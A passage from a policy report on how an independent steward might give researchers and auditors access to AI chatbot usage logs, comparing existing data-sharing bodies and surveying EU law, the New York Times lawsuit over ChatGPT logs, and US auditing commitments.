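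The ruling left the system running (Sidley, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*). The SEC approved cost cuts in September 2025. In February 2026 it declined to immediately stop CAT's operators from spending money collected under the old plan (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). By May 2026, Citadel Securities and the trade group were back in court over another SEC order (Berry and Coleman, 2026, *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*).

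#### The fight over names

CAT originally collected investors' names, addresses and years of birth as well as their trades. Critics objected that the government was gathering information on millions of people not suspected of anything, and that thieves could steal it. A separate lawsuit, *Davidson v. Atkins*, challenges CAT as unconstitutional. In the Washington Examiner's *The SEC’s CAT has hidden in alleys long enough* (2026), a group that supports the lawsuit calls CAT a "massive, invasive database of Americans' personal information".

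The SEC has given way on much of this. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* reports that in February 2025 the agency limited the customer data that CAT receives, and that it has since considered ending the collection of personal customer information altogether. Investigators can still use a code to follow a customer from one broker to another, and ask the broker for the name when they need it. Linking accounts across companies therefore does not require a central list of names.

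#### A government takeover

In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. The SEC would own and operate CAT, Congress would pay for it, and exchanges and brokers would send in much the same data as before (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. FINRA and SIFMA, the main trade group for brokers, had called for changes to the funding and oversight, according to Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

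The proposal would stop exchanges from spending brokers' money, but it would also make the log depend on Congress's annual budget. It is unlikely to satisfy people who object to the government having the data at all. Even so, CAT has survived a lost court case, a change of leadership at the SEC and years of hostility from the companies that pay for it, which together would probably have ended a voluntary body.

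### Mandate, immunity, money and control

| | ASIAS | Sentinel | UK Biobank | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone contribute? | No | No, although the FDA must have such a system | No | Yes, exchanges and brokers |
| Are contributors safe from punishment? | Mostly, except for crimes and deliberate acts | The studies concern other companies' products | Volunteers have no conduct to punish | No |
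| Who pays? | FAA | FDA | Charities, public funders and researchers' fees | Exchanges and brokers; Congress under the 2026 proposal |
| Do contributors govern it? | Airlines share control with the FAA | Partners control their own records; the FDA chooses the questions | No; funders have seats on the board | Exchanges do, but most brokers do not |
| What can outsiders learn? | General lessons, but no airline's record | Results for named drugs | Whatever approved researchers publish | Very little, except through enforcement cases |

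No single feature explains why all four have lasted. Three depend on voluntary contributions, and the one with the strongest legal mandate has had the most trouble in court. Contributors govern only some of them. Governments or large charities pay most of the three voluntary bodies' costs, an advantage that Driver's Seat and LunaDNA lacked, so none of the three has to find a customer for its findings.

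The voluntary bodies also avoid asking contributors to incriminate themselves. Airlines get immunity, insurers report on other companies' drugs, and UK Biobank's volunteers are not under investigation. CAT, however, collects evidence that could be used against the companies supplying it, and the law has to compel them to take part.

### Where chat logs differ

An AI developer's logs are evidence about its own product, much as a drug company's records are when it holds the only data on its drug's side effects. The developer would therefore find a voluntary scheme like Sentinel much less attractive than an insurer would. A steward could offer immunity, as the FAA does, but then nobody could use the steward's findings to hold the developer to account.

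The closest equivalent to Sentinel's insurers may be the developers' business customers. Hospitals, banks and law firms can keep their own records of their prompts and the model's replies, and they have no reason to hide faults in a product they bought from someone else. If their contracts and privacy law allowed it, a few dozen of them could convert their records to a common format and answer a steward's queries without involving the developer. This network would not cover teenagers confiding in a chatbot, but it would cover business use, which donated collections and most company studies largely miss.

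#### Conversations have no billing codes

Sentinel's common format works because insurers already record each drug and diagnosis as a standard code. AI conversations have no such codes, so a person or software has to read each one and decide what it is about, such as suicide.

The FDA's partners have faced the same problem with doctors' notes. In one project, researchers looked for psychiatric problems in patients who took montelukast, an asthma drug. Annotators labelled 4,200 notes to train software, which then processed more than 17 million notes on about 109,000 asthma patients. Including the notes considerably increased the share of patients with a recorded problem, so a study limited to coded records would have missed many of these patients.

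Good results on one subject do not guarantee good results on another. In another project, software detected suicide attempts in medical notes fairly well, scoring about 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.31 for sleep-related behaviours. Newer language models may well do better.

A log steward could at least copy Sentinel's rule that everyone runs the same program. The steward could send every developer the same openly available model, with the same instructions for counting users who discussed self-harm, instead of asking each developer for its own count. Any difference in the results would reflect the conversations rather than each company's definitions, provided that every developer ran the model on all its data.

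#### More intimate records

UK Biobank removes free text from clinical notes before researchers see the data, because what a doctor types can identify a patient. A chat log is almost entirely free text. If a steward removed that text, only the times, account codes and labels would remain, and no one could check whether the labels were right.

The breach at UK Biobank is therefore a strong argument for leaving conversations where they are and sending programs to them, as Sentinel does with patient records. Sentinel had not had a data breach when Abbott wrote. In the rare cases where totals are not enough, the FDA can ask a partner for the records of particular patients, for example to confirm that a drug reaction happened, but it requests as little identifying information as it can. A log steward's investigators would need to request individual records more often.

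#### A few direct rivals

Combined figures protect airlines partly because so many airlines contribute to them. An airline that subtracts its own incidents from a total for 47 airlines learns only the total for the other 46. But if a steward published a total of 1,200 hospital customers for two AI developers, one with 900 and the other with 300, the larger developer could subtract its own 900 and learn that its rival has 300.

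With only three or four large contributors, a steward would have to publish commercial figures as ranges or after a delay. For safety failures, it might be better to name each company, as Sentinel names each drug, because users choosing a chatbot would learn little from an average of four products.

A small group also gives each member more power. Sentinel could lose one of its insurers and still cover tens of millions of people, but a steward for chatbot logs that lost OpenAI would lose the largest service. OpenAI could therefore bargain for weaker terms before joining and threaten to leave later. Developers might voluntarily pool evidence about spammers and fraudsters, who harm all of them. They are much less likely to share evidence that one company's chatbot is more dangerous than the others, so a steward would probably need a law like the one behind CAT to obtain it.

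## What laws and courts already require

As of December 2026, no law requires an AI developer to give its usage logs to an independent steward. But EU regulators can require some companies to give researchers access to internal data, and American judges can order a developer to produce users' conversations for a lawsuit.

### How a researcher gets internal data under EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Article 40 requires these services to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health, children or users' mental well-being.

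Researchers can ask a company directly for data that are already public. For internal data they need a regulator's approval, under rules the Commission laid down in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). The procedure opened in October 2025. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), it has five steps:

1. The researcher describes the study and the data it needs on an EU website. The application can go to the national regulator where the researcher's institution is based, or to the one where the company has its EU base.
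2. The regulator in the company's country decides, normally within 80 working days. If another regulator received the application, it only gives an initial opinion.
3. If the answer is yes, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets out the data and the conditions of access.
4. The company can ask for changes, for example because it does not have the data or because sharing them would expose trade secrets. It can also propose mediation, but the regulator still decides.
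5. The researcher receives a copy of the data, or analyses them in a secure environment that the company or a third party runs.

Most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of these decisions. It would also decide on requests to OpenAI, whose EU company is Irish. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data safe. They must also need the data and the period they ask for, study systemic risks in the EU, and publish their results free of charge.

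On paper, this puts researchers in a much stronger position than they had under the voluntary access that Facebook and Anthropic offered. The company does not choose the researchers or approve the findings, and it cannot refuse access on the basis of commercial interests alone. Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as published by the Law Reform Commission, a company must provide access once the regulator issues a reasoned request. Matheson, an Irish law firm, notes that the company can challenge the request in court and that researchers can lose their access at any time.

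Companies still know far more than researchers about what data exist, as Meta did in 2020. The EU addresses this with a catalogue in which each company describes the data it holds. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data that it omits. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, found the catalogues superficial so far.

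Eighty working days is about sixteen weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic delete some business and developer logs after 30 days, so the records of an incident could disappear before the regulator decides whether anyone may see them. The published procedure does not appear to require a company to keep the records until the regulator decides.

### Forty-nine applications, none approved

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most concerned social media, although some covered AI features. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) reported that a Commission official acknowledged nobody had yet obtained access but thought regulators were getting closer to granting it. Regulators had still approved no applications by Weller's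 talk in mid-September, and there appears to be no public report of an approval since.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the rejections in *If at first you don’t succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted TikTok's data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and two members had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions.

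All three applicants worked full time at Dutch universities but could not prove it, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. More serious failures included giving too little detail about security and about why they needed data for the period they had chosen. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure rather than a research proposal, and that a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer should work on it from the start.

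A steward could employ these specialists permanently, keep a secure environment ready for inspection, and help one university after another through the same procedure. Few academics could justify setting all this up for a single study.

AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin research group, also applied in the first week. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the results. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) implies that the group already has access, but this conflicts with Weller's account, given twelve days later.

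X rejected about three-quarters of requests for public data and TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to conference notes on Snurblog, Bruns's website. The Commission has enforced this part of the law. It obtained binding commitments from AliExpress, and its first fine under the DSA, against X, partly concerned access for researchers. It has not been able to enforce the rules on internal data because no regulator has sent a company a request for it.

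### A request to Microsoft without legal force

The best evidence of what such a request could obtain from a chatbot company comes from AlgorithmWatch, which in 2024 was testing how chatbots answered questions about three German state elections. To check whether its test questions resembled voters' own, it asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain election terms appeared in users' prompts. It modelled the request on Article 40, but the procedure for internal data was not yet in force, so it had to rely on goodwill and the EU's election guidelines.

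Microsoft supplied monthly counts for a few keywords and counts for four-day periods around the elections. Marsh, who worked on the project, reports that election-related prompts rose from 2,000–4,000 per state in August to more than 6,000 in September. Data from a similar request before the 2025 federal election showed that many more prompts mentioned the far-right AfD than any other party.

The researchers could not see what anyone had asked, so they could not tell whether a prompt that mentioned the AfD came from a supporter, an opponent or a student writing an essay. The monthly totals were also hard to interpret. Saxony and Thuringia voted on 1 September, so nearly all of that month's prompts there came after the vote, when people may have been asking who had won. The four-day counts helped, but the researchers could not use what they had learned to refine the request.

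Marsh still found Microsoft more helpful than Google, although the researchers had no way to check its counts against the logs.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The DSA has no category for chatbots, but ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of that function. The extra duties that come with designation start to apply in January 2027, so in December 2026 researchers can prepare applications for data but cannot yet compel OpenAI to supply any.

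The main uncertainty is whether those duties cover ordinary conversations. Many exchanges with ChatGPT involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, which suggests that it could also exclude ordinary chats with ChatGPT. But OpenAI must assess the risks of its search service and "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think could include the chat function.

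Under a narrow reading, a researcher could study which newspapers ChatGPT cites when someone asks about an election. Studying conversations like those of Adam Raine, a teenager who confided in the chatbot for months, would require a broad reading. OpenAI has good reason to argue for the narrow reading, and a court may have to decide.

Even under the broad reading, researchers must apply separately for each service, and Article 40 gives them no rights over a chatbot that the Commission has not designated, such as Claude. They could not, for example, use one application to look for fifty spam accounts split between OpenAI and Anthropic.

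Designation also brings a yearly independent audit. OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, as other large platforms do, but it must provide the data the auditor needs. The Commission and the Irish regulator can also demand data to check whether OpenAI is obeying the DSA. The auditor and regulators may well see ChatGPT's internal records before any academic does.

#### Sharing logs with competitors

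Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, already forces Google to share usage records on a large scale, though for a different reason. Google must license search data to competitors so that they can improve their own products. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records that include a rough location, for five years, at prices based on cost.

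Google wanted a filter that would have removed more than 90% of distinct queries, but the Commission rejected it. A regulator can evidently set detailed terms for sharing logs when the law gives it the power. The dispute resembles the one over minimum group sizes in chat logs.

Companies that license Google's search data must pass external audits from January 2027, but it is less clear who will check Google. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, objects that nobody outside Google will audit Google's own figures on costs and filtering (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). An independent steward could audit them. Vermeulen and Lemoine think this law might eventually apply to OpenAI too, but it would still be meant to help competitors rather than auditors.

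### What the EU's AI Act makes companies record

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, to automatically record events that help to identify risks. Both the supplier and the business that uses the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can ask to see them.

An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, but a recruitment tool built on the same model would be. The logs do not have to contain every word a user types. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems like the recruitment tool. The delay was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists the AI part of that package as final.

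The other duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to archive users' conversations. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on these duties. Its measure 3.5 calls for developers to monitor models after release and lists privacy-preserving analysis of their inputs and outputs as one possible method.

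Under the same measure, developers should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it exists. An evaluator could then find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but not how many users have tried to get such help, because the access doesn't include usage logs.

Asimov's Addendum suggests a company could meet the monitoring measure by letting regulators see part of the usage data it already collects, through a secure connection with limited access. A steward could run that connection for several companies, but the code does not call for a steward.

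The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026). It can demand documents and other information, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. It could probably ask for monitoring results, and perhaps some of the underlying logs, if it needed them to check whether a developer was obeying the Act. An independent steward might serve as one of the experts, but it would then work for the Commission, which would decide what to investigate, and confidentiality rules would limit what the steward could publish.

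### The lawsuit over ChatGPT's logs

The largest known transfer of chatbot conversations to outsiders who could oppose the developer came from a copyright dispute. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

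#### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would destroy the evidence by deleting their conversations. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or businesses whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing.

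OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data ended in September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved.

#### Twenty million conversations

The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. After the publishers accepted the smaller number, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that seemed to involve the publishers' articles. It argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case.

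Wang rejected the idea in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She reasoned that conversations without copied articles could also matter because they bore on OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He distinguished the logs from secret wiretaps because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI.

Auditors need the irrelevant conversations for a similar reason. Even if OpenAI's figure of 99.99% irrelevant was exactly right, the sample would contain 2,000 relevant conversations. An auditor who received only those 2,000 could not calculate how common they were or check whether OpenAI's search had missed others.

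A random sample of this size would be very useful for monitoring. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations should appear about 200 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 7% (one standard error). No voluntary programme described so far has given outsiders this many full conversations chosen at random from a developer's own logs.

But the publishers' lawyers and experts may use the conversations only for the lawsuit. If they found a chatbot encouraging self-harm, the court's confidentiality rules would probably stop them from making that public. The sample is also old, and the publishers needed many months of expensive argument to get it. A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose evidence about one dispute, but it is a poor way to monitor a product that changes every few weeks.

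### Any custodian can receive a court order

OpenAI did not want to keep the deleted chats or hand over the sample, and an independent steward could be in the same position. American courts can order people outside a lawsuit to produce records they hold. A fiduciary duty to users would oblige a steward to resist an unreasonable demand, but would not let it disobey a court order. The steward would also have less money for lawyers than OpenAI has.

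A court order can also override a promise to delete data. If a steward tells users that it will erase their conversations after a year, and a court orders it in the eleventh month to preserve them, it would have to keep them. The steward can therefore honestly promise only to delete conversations after a year unless a court forbids it.

Developers sometimes keep records much longer than users realise. Christakis found that conversations selected for human review can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for seven. Christakis proposes a "sealed mode" for health and other sensitive subjects, with short retention, little human review, and encryption that limits what the company can read. This would reduce the data that courts could obtain or thieves could steal, but it would also hide many of the conversations researchers would most want to study.

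A steward could reduce the risk in the same way, by holding as little data as possible. If it only sent queries to the developers' servers, a litigant could demand its questions, results and correspondence, but would have to go to the developers for the conversations. A donation archive lacks this protection because it holds the conversations itself, but it could at least store them separately from the donors' names and destroy the link between the two once it no longer needed to contact donors.

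Legislatures can also protect certain data from disclosure. American health agencies issue certificates of confidentiality, which let researchers refuse most legal demands for information that identifies their participants. A steward that studied chatbots and mental health might qualify, though a general archive of conversations probably would not. Congress went further and barred courts from obtaining individuals' answers from the Census Bureau. A law that created a log steward could include a similar rule, but victims of a harmful chatbot might then lose access to evidence they need.

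### Auditors and evaluators inside American companies

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the White House announced on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

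The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards. It is also unclear whether the auditors will see usage logs. An auditor could read no conversations and still confirm that a company has a safety team and a complaints procedure.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that would make such differences visible. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and to answer to a separate body that could revoke their accreditation. They recommend standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

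Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the leading companies. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules supposedly written to restrain the large companies would end up serving them.

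Evaluators inside a company could ask its engineers questions every day, and would be more likely than visiting evaluators to learn which records exist. But because they share an office with the staff, they may come to see the company's problems as the staff do. Their independence would depend on who paid them, who could remove them, and whether they could publish without the company's consent.

### Possible roles for a steward

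| Legal route | Who gets the data | Are ordinary chats covered? | What a steward could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 40 | Researchers whom a regulator approves | Unclear for ChatGPT; duties start in January 2027 | Apply as a research organisation, or run the secure environment |
| AI Act | Authorities and experts whom the Commission appoints | Possibly, if the Commission needs them | Test models or analyse records for the Commission |
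| American lawsuit | The parties' lawyers and experts | Yes, within limits the judge sets | Hold or analyse the records as a neutral expert |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Unknown | Work as an auditor, with the developer as its client |

Running the secure environment under Article 40 is the most promising of these roles, because the procedure already allows a third party to do it. The steward could check each delivery for missing users, keep a record of every analysis, and stop the developer from watching the researchers work, but it would not choose the studies. The Irish regulator would have to name the steward in the reasoned request, and someone would have to pay it.

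A non-profit steward might also qualify as a research organisation and apply in its own right. EU law would deny it that status if a developer had decisive influence over it and got preferential access to its results. But each application must concern a particular study of systemic risk, so a steward would need a new law to receive logs continuously and look for problems nobody had predicted.
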